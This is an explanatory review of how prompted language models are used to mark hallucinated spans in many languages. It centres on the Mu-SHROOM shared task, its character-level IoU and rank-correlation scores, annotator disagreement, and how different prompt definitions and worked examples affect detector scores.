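# Prompting large language models to mark hallucinated spans in many languages

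## The task, the shared test set and the scores

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, and it writes just as fluently when its facts are wrong as when they are right. Researchers call the wrong or unsupported parts hallucinations. Most early detectors gave a whole answer a yes-or-no verdict or a single score. To mark hallucinated spans, a detector must identify exactly which words are unsupported.

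Marking the hallucinated spans has a practical advantage over judging the whole answer. Suppose a model answers a question about a composer in four sentences and gets one date wrong. A negative verdict on the whole answer leaves the reader distrusting all four sentences, but if only the date is marked, an editor can correct it and keep the rest. Huang and Lane (2026) make this argument in *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark that pools six human-labelled datasets, and add that marked spans can serve as a fine-grained signal for training models to hallucinate less. However, spans are hard to label and score. Two people who agree that an answer is wrong may still disagree about where the error starts and stops, and Huang and Lane count ambiguous boundaries and noisy labels among the remaining problems.

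The answering model is the model that wrote the text being checked. The reference is the text used to check the answer. It can be a Wikipedia page, a set of search results or sometimes another model's answer. A hallucinated span is a stretch of characters in the answer that states something the reference does not support, so even a true statement can count as hallucinated. A trained detector is a model whose weights developers have fitted on labelled examples of hallucinated spans. A prompted detector is a general language model that receives the task as written instructions, without that training.

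The prompt usually defines what counts as a hallucination. If it includes worked examples, it is called a few-shot prompt; if it gives only instructions, it is zero-shot. It also specifies an output format, such as a list of quoted strings in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) or a corrected copy of the answer, which a program then compares with the original. It may include a reference, without which the detector can rely only on what it learned in training. The prompt may be in a different language from the answer.

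### From SHROOM to Mu-SHROOM

Most of the multilingual evidence on prompted detectors comes from a series of shared tasks. The organisers of a shared task publish a dataset without the test labels, let any team submit predictions, and score all of them the same way. SHROOM, the Shared-task on Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes, first ran in 2024 at SemEval, a yearly workshop on how well language systems handle meaning. It covered only English, and teams gave each output a single label.

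*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of 4,000 outputs, 1,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. They came from systems built for three specific tasks: translating into English, paraphrasing, and definition modelling, where a model writes a dictionary definition of a word from an example of its use. Five annotators recruited through the paid platform Prolific judged each output by answering the question "Does the following AI output only contain information supported by the Reference?" The majority answer became the label. An output counts as supported if a reader can infer it from the reference. For example, "my tie is blue" is supported if the reference says the tie is the colour of the sky.

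Teams received two scores. Accuracy was the share of outputs they labelled correctly. Calibration was the rank correlation between a system's probability for each output and the share of annotators who called that output a hallucination. The organisers' baseline was a simple prompted detector that gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the reference and the output, asked for yes or no, and used the probability of the model's first word as its confidence. On the track where teams had no access to the model behind each output, the baseline reached an accuracy of 0.697, against 0.593 for always choosing the more common label. Where teams did have access, the figures were 0.745 and 0.633. Depending on the track, 64 to 71 per cent of the 42 teams beat the baseline.

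The more lasting result was that the annotators disagreed on 29 to 32 per cent of the items, often reasonably. In one case, they disagreed about whether "cigarette" covers anything one can roll and smoke or only tobacco. Mickus and colleagues concede that five annotators are few and that a larger pool might have settled some of these cases. They also found that the top teams' results on the more difficult items were consistent with random guessing. If people disagree this much over a yes-or-no label for a single sentence, they are likely to disagree more when asked to mark where a hallucination starts and ends.

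*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) presents Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 edition of the task, which moved from narrow systems to general-purpose, instruction-tuned language models and from labelling whole outputs to marking spans of characters. It covers 14 languages: Arabic, Basque, Catalan, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Spanish and Swedish. They range from high-resource languages, with plenty of text available for training models, to low-resource ones with little. The dividing line varies from paper to paper, but English is high-resource and Basque low-resource by any definition. The answers came from 38 models, and 43 teams made 2,618 submissions.

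### How the organisers made the data

The organisers chose Wikipedia pages and wrote one closed question for each, meaning a question with a definite answer found on the page. They then gave models the question without the page, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in training. From these answers, the organisers picked by hand ones that seemed to contain errors.

Because of that last step, the test set consists mostly of bad answers and can't be used to estimate how often any model hallucinates. Huang and Lane counted the English part: the average answer has 45.6 words, of which annotators marked 15.7, and the marked share averages about a third per answer. In their other source of open questions, FAVABench, the marked share is 14 per cent. In RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries that models wrote with the source text in front of them, it is 3 to 4 per cent. *Lowest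 Span Confidence* (2026), which reuses Mu-SHROOM's English, German, Chinese and Arabic test sets, reports only three to seven answers without a hallucinated span in each. That is too few to show much about how well a detector leaves good text unmarked, which may be the ability that matters most in daily use.

The annotators used the Wikipedia page as their reference. At least three marked each answer, with up to twelve in English, six in Spanish and up to six in Chinese. The organisers defined a hallucination as content that contains or describes facts the reference does not support, meaning that the answer is more specific than the available information allows. They told annotators to mark the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct, and to prefer content words such as names and numbers to function words such as "is" and "of".

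The rule reduces disagreement between annotators but doesn't eliminate it. If an answer reads "The bridge opened in 1932" and the page gives 1930, the rule, read literally, marks only the final "2". Most people would mark the whole year, and a detector that marked only the digit would then find a quarter of the span. Two annotators could also follow the instructions and mark spans of very different lengths in the answer "Yes, she won gold in Atlanta in 1996", about an athlete who never won a medal. One might change "Yes" and strike out everything after it, while another might mark "gold" because the athlete did compete in Atlanta that year.

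Ten languages have a validation set of about 50 labelled answers each, which teams could study before the test, and a test set of about 150 each. Catalan, Czech, Basque and Farsi have only a test set, of about 100 labelled answers each, which brings the whole test set to some 1,900 answers. The organisers also released unlabelled answers in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. Teams had no official labelled answers in the four test-only languages for tuning prompts or for use as worked examples, so any examples had to come from another language or from the team's own labelling. The questions also came without the annotators' Wikipedia pages, so a team that wanted its detector to check an answer against a text had to find the text.

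Mu-SHROOM is also limited by the age of its answering models, which date from 2024 or before. Many were small open models whose mistakes can be crude by later standards. In *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that any benchmark built on the outputs of a fixed set of models loses diagnostic value as new models replace them. SHROOM-Visions, the fourth round of the series, covered answers about images in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Its organisers drew on a dataset that includes 1,600 items with errors written by people. Annotators agreed with each other more on these items than on model outputs. Detector rankings on the human-written items also matched rankings on model outputs more closely than rankings on different models' outputs matched each other. Mu-SHROOM has no human-written items, so its results remain tied to models from 2024 or before.

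### The two scores

Mu-SHROOM compares the spans a detector marks with those the annotators marked, character by character. This avoids having to define a word, since no single definition fits Chinese, Finnish and Arabic, and it allows partial credit for a span that overlaps the right one.

The first score is intersection over union, or IoU. Let G be the set of characters that a majority of annotators marked and P the set that the detector marked. Then

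IoU = |G ∩ P| / |G ∪ P|

or, in words, the characters marked by both sides divided by the characters marked by either. If both sets are empty the fraction is undefined and the detector scores 1. If the annotators marked nothing and the detector marked even one character, it scores 0. The score for a language is the plain average over its answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one.

In the invented answer "The capital of France is Berlin.", the gold span "Berlin" makes up 6 of the 32 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. A detector that marks only "Berlin" scores 6/6, or 1. One that marks "is Berlin" scores 6/9, or 0.67, because 6 of the 9 characters it marked are correct. One that marks the whole sentence scores 6/32, or 0.19. Extra characters lower the score more when the correct span is short. The three extra characters in "is Berlin" lower it from 1 to 0.67, but three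 extra characters next to a correct span of 100 would lower it only to 0.97.

The gold span comes from a vote. Suppose two of three annotators mark "Berlin" in the sentence and the third marks "is Berlin". All three have marked the six letters of "Berlin", so each of those letters gets a probability of 1. Only one has marked "is" and the space after it, so those three characters get 1/3. The remaining 23 characters get 0. "Berlin" is the only part that a majority marked, so it becomes the gold span. If one of the other two annotators had also marked "is", the gold span would have been "is Berlin", and a detector that marked only "Berlin" would have scored 0.67 instead of 1.

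The second score uses the probabilities directly. Write g(c) for the share of annotators who marked character c, and p(c) for the detector's probability that c belongs to a hallucinated span. Replace every value by its rank among the characters of the answer, giving tied characters the average of the ranks they occupy. The correlation score is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, known as Spearman's ρ:

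ρ = cov(rank g, rank p) / (sd(rank g) · sd(rank p))

where cov is the covariance and sd the standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1, and the score for a language is again an average over answers. The 2024 task had also used Spearman's ρ, but across outputs: it showed whether a system was more confident about the outputs that more people had rejected. In Mu-SHROOM the correlation runs across the characters inside one answer.

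Ranks are uninformative when every value is the same. This happens in the gold annotations when no annotator marked anything, and in the detector's output when it marks nothing or gives every character the same probability. For an answer without hallucinations, a detector therefore scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks any part of the answer, as with IoU. An empty prediction also scores 0 when the answer contains marked text.

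In the Berlin example, the 23 unmarked characters share the average rank 12, "is" and its space share 25, and the letters of "Berlin" share 29.5. A detector that gives "Berlin" a probability of 1 and everything else 0 produces two ranks, 13.5 for 26 characters and 29.5 for six. The rank correlation is then 0.86. The table shows this output and four others.

| Detector's output | IoU | Correlation score |
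|---|---|---|
| "Berlin" at probability 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| "is Berlin" at probability 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| "Berlin" at 0.9, "is" and its space at 0.2; span given as "Berlin" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whole sentence at probability 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The detector with the perfect IoU has a lower correlation score than the one that marked too much, because the latter ranked "is" above the characters that nobody had marked, as the annotators had. The two scores can diverge whenever a detector's output has fewer distinct levels than the annotators' votes. The third row also shows that the size of the probabilities does not affect the correlation score, because the formula uses only their order. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 get a perfect correlation score against true shares of 1 and one third. A good correlation score therefore does not guarantee that a detector's 0.9 means a 90% chance.

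Later benchmarks score detectors differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable with Mu-SHROOM's. For the 2026 round on images, Vázquez and colleagues kept both scores and added a third for the type of error, but they count a character towards IoU if its probability is above 0, so a single annotator can extend the gold span. In the example, the gold span becomes "is Berlin", so a detector marking "is Berlin" scores 1 and one marking "Berlin" scores 0.67, the reverse of the 2025 result. Huang and Lane use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked text that is truly hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated text that the detector marked), and they count tokens, the word-like units into which a program splits text, instead of characters. For a single answer measured in the same units, F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.67 corresponds to an F1 of 0.8. This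 conversion does not hold for averages over many answers, and it does not account for the difference between tokens and characters. Still, F1 tends to be higher than IoU for the same marked spans.

### Agreement between annotators, and the baselines

Vazquez and colleagues list high disagreement between annotators over spans as one of the open problems of the task. Agreement scores can be low because annotators mark different words for the same error or because some of them see no error at all, and only the second means that they disagree about the facts. In the Berlin example, all three annotators found the same error and would have made the same correction, but their pairwise IoU scores are 1, 0.67 and 0.67, an average of 0.78. The average would be much lower for an answer where one of the three missed the error altogether.

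Either way, the disagreement limits how high scores can go in practice. A detector cannot match a majority label more reliably than a new set of annotators would reproduce it. With three annotators, one person changing their mind can reverse a majority, as the example of "is" showed. With twelve, as for some English answers, one change can do so only if the panel is evenly divided. The number of annotators can also explain part of a gap between two languages' correlation scores. Three people can produce only four values for a character (0, one third, two thirds and 1), while twelve can produce thirteen, so the English labels may contain gradations that most other languages' labels cannot.

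The organisers supplied three baselines. The first marks every character, the second marks none, and the third is a small neural model that they trained to label tokens.

Any IoU is best compared with that of the mark-all baseline. On a single answer, the baseline's score is the share of characters in the gold span, as with the 6/32 above, so its average is the average share of hallucinated text. In English that share is about a third, according to Huang and Lane's word count, so an English detector with an IoU of 0.35 does no better than the baseline. The baseline also varies by language because the amount of hallucinated text does, and this alone makes raw scores a poor guide to how well a detector handles each language. For example, an IoU of 0.60 is far above a baseline of 0.20 but only a little above one of 0.50.

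Marking nothing scores 1 on IoU for each answer without hallucinations and 0 for every other answer. With three to seven such answers in about 150, the average is between 0.02 and 0.05. The neural baseline scored well below the mark-all baseline on IoU, which reflects the density of errors in these answers more than the merits of marking everything. The order is reversed on the correlation score. A constant output does not rank anything, so it gets zero on any answer where the annotators' marks vary, while even a weak model scores above zero if its predictions tend in the right direction. A detector has to beat the baselines on both scores before its marks are worth a closer look.

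A detector that marks too much text can still score well when errors are dense. Huang and Lane tested PsiloQA, a trained detector, on several datasets. It reached an F1 of 0.556 on the English Mu-SHROOM answers but 0.072 on RAGTruth's question-answering part, where about 4 per cent of the words are unsupported. A high F1 is harder to reach when there are few errors, but other detectors scored above 0.6 on the same RAGTruth answers. Huang and Lane attribute PsiloQA's drop to marking too much, which testing on Mu-SHROOM alone would not have revealed.

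### How far to trust small differences

Shared tasks end in a ranking, but the order might change if the teams were tested on other questions. The usual way to check is to resample, which means drawing new test sets at random from the existing answers thousands of times and counting how often each team stays ahead of the one ranked just below it. This imitates the effect of the organisers choosing somewhat different questions. A team that stays ahead in nearly every draw has a reliable lead, while one that does so in only six draws out of ten is practically tied with the team below it.

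A rough calculation shows how large a gap between two detectors' scores must be to be reliable on test sets of Mu-SHROOM's size. IoU varies widely between answers, with many values near 0 and many near 1. If the difference between two detectors on the same answer has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for such scores, the standard error of the average difference over 150 answers is 0.3 divided by the square root of 150, or about 0.024. A lead of 0.02 is smaller than one standard error, so the order would reverse in roughly one resampled test set in five. With the 100 answers of a test-only language, it would reverse in about one in four. A lead of 0.05 on 150 answers is a little over two standard errors, so the order would hold in almost every resampled test set.

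A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two entries' scores in one language is no evidence that one method is better. The difference has to reach about 0.05 before it counts as evidence. This threshold is higher for detectors that fail on quite different answers, and lower for two versions of one prompt, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same answers.

The sound answers add noise because each scores either 0 or 1, a difference that moves the average over 150 answers by 0.007. If a language has seven sound answers, a detector that marks a stray word in each of them scores nearly 0.05 lower than one that marks nothing in them, even if the two are equal on everything else. That is a real difference in behaviour, but it rests on seven answers, and the next seven might have gone the other way. *Lowest Span Confidence* also warns that single examples can shift its results on these sets.

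The teams made 2,618 submissions, an average of about 60 each. That would be about four per language if every team had entered all 14 languages, and more where teams entered fewer. When a team tries several variants on the same test set and reports the best, the reported score is on average a little too high, because the best variant has usually also been lucky. The same bias affects experiments with prompts. If a team compares two wordings on the 50 validation answers for one language, the standard error is about 0.04, on the assumption made above, and a gain of 0.05 from the better wording would disappear in about one in eight resampled sets.

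Gains across many languages are stronger evidence than a lead in one, so a prompt change that raises scores by 0.02 in twelve of the fourteen languages is better supported than one that raises them by 0.06 in Czech. Over all 1,900 test answers, the standard error falls to about 0.007, and an advantage of 0.02 is hard to attribute to chance if the answers are independent.

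## How the prompt defines a hallucination

Mu-SHROOM's annotators all used one definition of a hallucination, but teams were free to put a different one in their prompts. Three teams that each came first in at least one language used definitions that differ from the annotators' and from one another. They differ in how they treat true statements that are missing from the reference, spelling, and text that is correct but irrelevant. Definitions also vary in the wider field. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detectors and benchmarks, observes that researchers often train and test "hallucination detection" methods on substantially different problems.

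### The definitions that teams used

The team from the National Technical University of Athens wrote the most detailed definition. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Karkani, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) told their models that a hallucination is fluent but incorrect output, which may fail to answer the question, contain something false or "not a validated fact", contradict itself, or contain misspelled words. Misspellings seem to conflict with "fluent", but the team had seen them in the data. Of 55 hallucinations that annotators had marked in the validation set, the team classified 31 as factual errors, 10 as mismatches with the question, 8 as misspellings and 6 as contradictions. The definition doesn't mention a reference, and the team told the model to rely on its own sources of knowledge, so the model might or might not mark a true statement that it can't confirm.

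In *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used two main prompts that define the target differently. In the extraction prompt, they first ask for parts of the answer that state facts "not supported by the context", meaning the search results they supplied, which is close to the annotators' definition. A few lines later they ask the model to mark sentences or parts that seem "incorrect, incomplete, misleading, or irrelevant", and at the end they ask for spans as short as possible. These instructions conflict. A detector can't mark what an incomplete answer leaves out, so it can only mark a sentence in which every word may be right. The Wikipedia page may fully support an irrelevant sentence, in which case the annotators had no reason to mark it.

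UCSC's correction prompt does not define a hallucination. The team asked the model to correct the answer with the fewest changes and to leave spelling mistakes alone. A program then marked the changed words. This resembles the annotators' instruction to mark the fewest characters that someone would have to edit. However, correcting an answer does not require changing a true detail that the reference omits.

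Huang and Lane, two members of the UCSC team, later revised the extraction prompt for SHAM-Bench. They dropped "incomplete" and the invitation to mark whole sentences, but kept "misleading" and "irrelevant". With this prompt and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5-mini had an average recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.55 on the English Mu-SHROOM answers. It marked nearly everything the annotators had marked, along with much that they hadn't. The prompt's broad wording may be one cause of the extra marking, although these figures don't distinguish its effect from that of the model's own tendencies.

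Asking for the shortest possible span can also lower a detector's score, because annotators often didn't mark the shortest span. *Enoki* (2026), which presents a detector that works at several levels of detail, gives an example from the English test set. The question is how far back collage techniques go, and Wikipedia traces paper collage to 10th-century Japan. The contradiction lies in a very small part of the answer, but the annotation covers a much broader phrase. A detector that marked only the contradiction would get a lower IoU than one that marked the whole phrase.

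The third team, from Central China Normal University (CCNU), wrote a prompt that calls information hallucinated if it is "factually incorrect, nonsensical", or unsupported by the question or known facts (Liu and Chen, 2025, *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*). They argue that question answering needs its own definition. An answer to a bare question has no source text to contradict, as a translation does, so the detector must first establish the facts. CCNU's detector drew them from the model's own answer to the question and from a summary of a Wikipedia search result.

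Liu and Chen also criticise the annotators' definition because its two halves, unsupported facts and answers more specific than the page allows, describe different faults. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers are expected to say only what they have grounds to believe (his maxim of Quality) and no more than the occasion requires (his maxim of Quantity). An unsupported claim breaks the first maxim, and an over-specific one breaks the second. For example, if an answer has already identified a particular Summer Olympics by its year, adding "Beijing, China" is arguably redundant but not necessarily false. Liu and Chen also say that the right level of detail is a matter of opinion, so annotators have to guess.

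The organisers' wording partly answers this objection. It ties specificity to the information on the page, so a careful reader would count a detail as too specific only if the page doesn't support it. The more serious fault is that the second half of the definition doesn't cover plain errors. An answer that gives 1932 when the page gives 1930 is wrong but exactly as specific as the page. Annotators presumably relied on the first half in such cases.

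### One answer, several sets of marks

Suppose a museum is free to enter, and its Wikipedia page gives 1930 as the opening year but has no information about tickets. An answering model writes "The musuem opened in 1932 and is free." The year is false, "free" is true but not supported by the page, and "musuem" is misspelled. They take up 4, 4 and 6 of the answer's 38 characters, respectively.

The table gives the IoU for four readings of the prompts. The annotators would mark "1932" and "free" on a plain reading of their definition. The last two columns give the IoU if they mark only the false year, or if they mark the misspelling as well.

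| Definition in the prompt | Detector marks | Gold: "1932", "free" | Gold: "1932" | Gold: all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA's four types | "musuem", "1932" | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| UCSC extraction, "not supported by the context" | "1932", "free" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| UCSC extraction, with "incorrect" taken to include spelling | all three | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| UCSC correction | "1932" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

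These detectors all caught the incorrect year and made no factual mistakes, but their scores range from 0.29 to 1 in every column. The AILS-NTUA row applies if the model can confirm that entry is free; otherwise, it may mark all three words. CCNU's definition gives the marks in the second or the fourth row, depending on whether the "known facts" include the ticket price. The UCSC correction model might also delete "and is free" for lack of support. It would then score 0.53 in the first column, hardly better than before, because the annotators left "and is" unmarked.

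The example deliberately uses very short correct spans, so one misspelling has a large effect on the score. In an answer with fifteen hallucinated words, marking or omitting one misspelling would barely change it.

### Experiments that change the definition

The three teams' scores can't be used to measure how much these choices matter on real answers, because the systems also differ in model, reference and output format. Even UCSC's two prompts ran on different models, GPT-4o-mini for extraction and the reasoning model o1 for correction. AILS-NTUA compared zero-shot with few-shot prompts, but both contained the same four-part definition.

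Liu and Chen ran a test that changed only the definition. Their detectors often marked typos and grammatical errors, which the annotators rarely marked, so they told the model to ignore both. The IoU of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 0.40 to 0.29 on English data. If they used the 50 validation answers, this drop is more than two standard errors under the assumptions made earlier, so it is probably real. They suggest that language models struggle to tell typos from hallucinations because both look like errors.

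It is hard to tell a misspelled name from a wrong one. One English question is whether Alberto Fouillioux ever played in a World Cup, and the answer begins "No, Albero Foulois was not". A reader could take this as a misspelling or as somebody else's name. This ambiguity may be why Karkani and colleagues counted 8 misspellings among 55 marked hallucinations, while Liu and Chen found that annotators seldom marked typos.

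A larger experiment points to another explanation for the drop. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared two criteria for judging whole answers. Let R be the reference and c a claim in the answer. Then the answer counts as hallucinated

- under reference faithfulness, if R fails to support at least one c;
- under factual correctness, if R contradicts at least one c, or if at least one c is a specific claim that is false.

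The criteria differ when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks, like "free" in the museum example. The team collected answers to 300 English questions from three small models, and a person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. Seven language models then judged the same answers, using prompts with one criterion or the other. The team measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people who labelled the same subset of 300 answers reached a kappa of 0.81.

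With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.31, 0.24 and 0.02 on the three sets of answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, it scored 0.78, 0.77 and 0.62. On the 300 answers from Mistral-7B, the faithfulness prompt led it to reject 144 that the annotator had accepted, though it missed no hallucinated ones. Claude Opus 4.7's scores barely changed, from 0.69–0.74 with the faithfulness prompt to 0.71–0.76 with the other, so two strong models responded very differently to the same faithfulness prompt. Valjakka and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to check whether the factual-correctness prompt did better only because it was more elaborate. The criterion made the difference, since giving the faithfulness criterion the longer prompt's structure brought no detectable gain and shortening the factual-correctness prompt did no harm.

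Llama-3-8B reacted in the opposite way to most of the other judges. When told to accept anything neither contradicted nor false, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers from Mistral-7B, up from 43 under the faithfulness prompt. It had passed a check on simple cases of the same rule, but it seems to have applied the exemption far too broadly to real answers. CCNU's result with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B fits this pattern, since that small model was told to ignore typos and may have left many false statements unmarked as well. A stronger model might not make this mistake, but nobody has published the same test on one.

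The size of these effects doesn't carry over to Mu-SHROOM, because Valjakka and colleagues used references of a few words, which leave almost any elaboration unsupported, whereas a whole Wikipedia page supports much more. The better criterion may also differ, because Mu-SHROOM's annotators judged whether text was supported. A prompt that asks only for false statements would tend to miss text they marked.

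Spelling out the criterion helped in a different task too. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method for recovering a model's instructions from its internal activations, and uses a language model to judge whether the recovered instructions contain anything made up. With the first prompt, the judge's agreement with human labels reached a kappa of 0.44. The team then wrote a second prompt that named the kinds of unsupported content to penalise, such as added conditions and changes of scope, and kappa rose to 0.71. They wrote it after seeing the first prompt's result and measured both on the same labels, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

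Among span-marking prompts, *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) comes closest to another test of the definition. It compares stricter and looser rules on how far the model should rely on its own knowledge or on the supplied documents. These rules mainly change which source the detector should trust, rather than what counts as a hallucination. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only the definition in a span-marking prompt and measure the effect in several languages. CCNU's test, which used one small model in one language, is the only direct evidence of the definition's effect.

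### Why the choice may matter more in some languages

The kinds of errors that answering models make give reason to expect differences between languages. Vazquez and colleagues sampled 100 outputs in each of nine languages and counted fluency errors and factual errors. One output could contain both.

| Language | Fluency errors | Factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 68 | 46 |
| Czech | 24 | 82 |
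| Catalan | 18 | 79 |
| Finnish | 16 | 87 |
| Chinese | 11 | 96 |
| Arabic | 7 | 97 |
| Italian | 3 | 70 |
| French | 1 | 57 |
| Spanish | 1 | 66 |

Counting misspellings as hallucinations will rarely change which spans a model marks in French, but it could often do so in Basque. In the museum example, marking the misspelling as well as the two unsupported words lowers IoU from 1 to 0.57. If one Basque answer in ten contained such a case, the average IoU for Basque would fall by about 0.04. At one in a hundred, the loss would be too small to notice. UCSC's correction prompt exempts spelling but not grammar, so if a model repaired a clumsy Basque sentence while fixing a date, the repairs would also be marked as hallucinated spans.

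These counts overstate the problem for the test set, because the organisers drew that sample separately and picked fluent answers for it. Fluency errors also include more than misspellings. AILS-NTUA included misspellings in its definition and still finished in the top 15 per cent of teams in Basque, so the clause can't have lowered its score much there, although translation and other components also contributed.

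Badly garbled text is a problem for every definition. Liu and Chen cite a Chinese answer that lists a director's films and attaches phrases such as "18% white people" to one of the titles. The phrase isn't a claim that anyone could check, and they found that annotators marked symbols like "%" inconsistently. CCNU's definition covers such text with the word "nonsensical", but the detector can't work out from it which symbols the annotators marked.

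### Did UCSC's detector beat people?

People who label without the official reference or guidelines also disagree with the official labels. When Huang and colleagues relabelled the English validation set, their annotators averaged an IoU of 0.43 and a correlation score of 0.40 against the organisers' labels. The best annotator reached 0.48 on both scores, and the lowest had 0.37 and 0.34. The team's best system scored 0.57 and 0.55. From its experience in the task, the team concluded that a simple prompt with good context can detect hallucinations with "better-than-human accuracy".

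That conclusion goes too far, because the experiment measures how well outsiders reproduce one panel's labels, which depends only partly on accuracy. The official labels are judgements by people who had the Wikipedia page in view. The UCSC team acknowledges that its annotators didn't have the exact pages and may have followed different guidelines. Someone who knows that the museum is free, and so leaves "free" unmarked, scores 0.50 without making a factual mistake.

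Prompt optimisation and search results also helped the detector. The 0.57 came from a prompt that the team had optimised automatically against the organisers' labels, which can fit a system to the annotators' conventions. This accounts for little of the gap, however, because an unoptimised extraction prompt with search results had already scored 0.55. The search results mattered more, since the same prompt scored 0.41 without them, slightly below the average annotator. The best annotator did better than that prompt without search results, a version that searched for the answer's claims (0.46) and a method based on a knowledge graph (0.23 at most), although Huang and colleagues write that all of their systems beat their best annotator. With only 50 answers, the best system's lead of 0.09 over the best annotator is about two standard errors.

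English was also an unfavourable language for the human side. Vazquez and colleagues measured agreement as the share of all text marked by anyone that the average annotator had marked. It was 0.45 on the English validation set, the lowest of any language, against 0.85 in Italian. They trace part of the difference to the larger English panels, since every extra annotator can add text that the others left alone. Huang and colleagues responded to the disagreement by devising a more lenient score for developing their system, MaxIoU, which compares a detector's marks A with those of whichever official annotator B<sub>i</sub> they match best:

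MaxIoU = max<sub>i</sub> |A ∩ B<sub>i</sub>| / |A ∪ B<sub>i</sub>|

Later work suggests that models may catch errors people overlook. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators reviewed cases where language models and the original annotators disagreed, and mostly sided with the models. But the adjudicators had read the models' explanations, which can sway a decision, as the study acknowledges. The study also attributes part of the disagreement to different ideas of what a hallucination is.

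A fairer comparison would score each official annotator's marks against the majority of the other annotators, and score the detector against the same majority. The human annotators would then all have worked from the same instructions and pages. Vazquez and colleagues have released the individual annotations, so this would require no new labelling.

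## Prompts with and without worked examples

Worked examples can clarify what a well-marked answer looks like, which even a careful definition leaves uncertain. Several Mu-SHROOM teams used them and others did not, but only AILS-NTUA published scores for prompts with and without examples in all 14 languages.

### AILS-NTUA's two prompts

Karkani and colleagues prompted two leading models of 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their zero-shot prompt describes the model as a hallucination detector and lists the team's four hallucination types. They tell the model to give an explanation first, then write "So the hallucinations are:" followed by the exact hallucinated words in quotation marks.

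The team asked for the explanation because it had improved accuracy in a trial on data from the 2024 task. With only a yes-or-no question, accuracy was 0.52 for Llama and 0.51 for Claude, which is worse than always choosing the more common label. Supplying a correct answer for comparison raised both to 0.55. When the team also asked the models to explain their thinking before the verdict, accuracy rose to 0.62 for Llama and 0.63 for Claude.

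The few-shot prompt adds five examples. Four use questions about the 2004 Olympics, and each illustrates one type of hallucination. In one, the answer places the Games in Florida, and the sample reply gives the correct location, Athens, and lists "Florida" as the error. The fifth example has a longer answer about the biggest church in Greece, with a reply that lists three errors. All five are in English, even when the answer to be checked is in Hindi or Chinese.

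The worked examples contain mistakes, though scores still rose when they were included. In one, the question is where the 2004 Games took place, and the answer reads "The Olympic Games of 2020 took place in London." The sample reply lists only "2020", although London hosted neither the 2004 nor the 2020 Games. In the church example, the sample reply lists "saint George" where the answer has "Saint George", although the instructions require an exact copy.

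| Language | Mark-all IoU | Zero-shot IoU | Few-shot IoU | Zero-shot correlation | Few-shot correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.47 | 0.212 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.401 |
| Spanish | 0.19 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.464 | 0.547 |
| Farsi | 0.20 | 0.492 | 0.558 | 0.583 | 0.547 |
| Finnish | 0.49 | 0.464 | 0.529 | 0.552 | 0.584 |
| English | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.487 | 0.511 | 0.635 |
| Czech | 0.26 | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.480 | 0.419 |
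| Italian | 0.28 | 0.597 | 0.657 | 0.692 | 0.765 |
| Catalan | 0.24 | 0.482 | 0.540 | 0.610 | 0.564 |
| French | 0.45 | 0.447 | 0.499 | 0.564 | 0.617 |
| Arabic | 0.36 | 0.379 | 0.425 | 0.484 | 0.636 |
| Swedish | 0.53 | 0.492 | 0.537 | 0.502 | 0.525 |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 0.581 | 0.624 | 0.666 | 0.676 |
| German | 0.35 | 0.531 | 0.564 | 0.583 | 0.466 |
| Basque | 0.37 | 0.431 | 0.458 | 0.530 | 0.555 |
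| Mean | 0.34 | 0.450 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.567 |

IoU rose in all 14 languages, by 0.056 on average. Some of the individual gains are small enough to be luck, but luck doesn't explain a rise in every language, and the average gain is about eight times the standard error for the whole test set. English examples seem to have helped about as much in other languages, where the gain averaged 0.055, as in English, where it was 0.062.

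Without examples, the detector scored below the mark-all baseline in Chinese, Finnish, French and Swedish. With examples, it scored above the baseline in Finnish and French, and slightly above it in Swedish, but remained far below it in Chinese.

### What the examples changed

The experiment can't show why the examples helped, because they do several things at once. They illustrate the definition and the output format, show how to reason from a fact to a span, and suggest how long a span should be. Every example also contains an error, so a model could infer that every answer has something to mark, which is true of nearly all answers in Mu-SHROOM.

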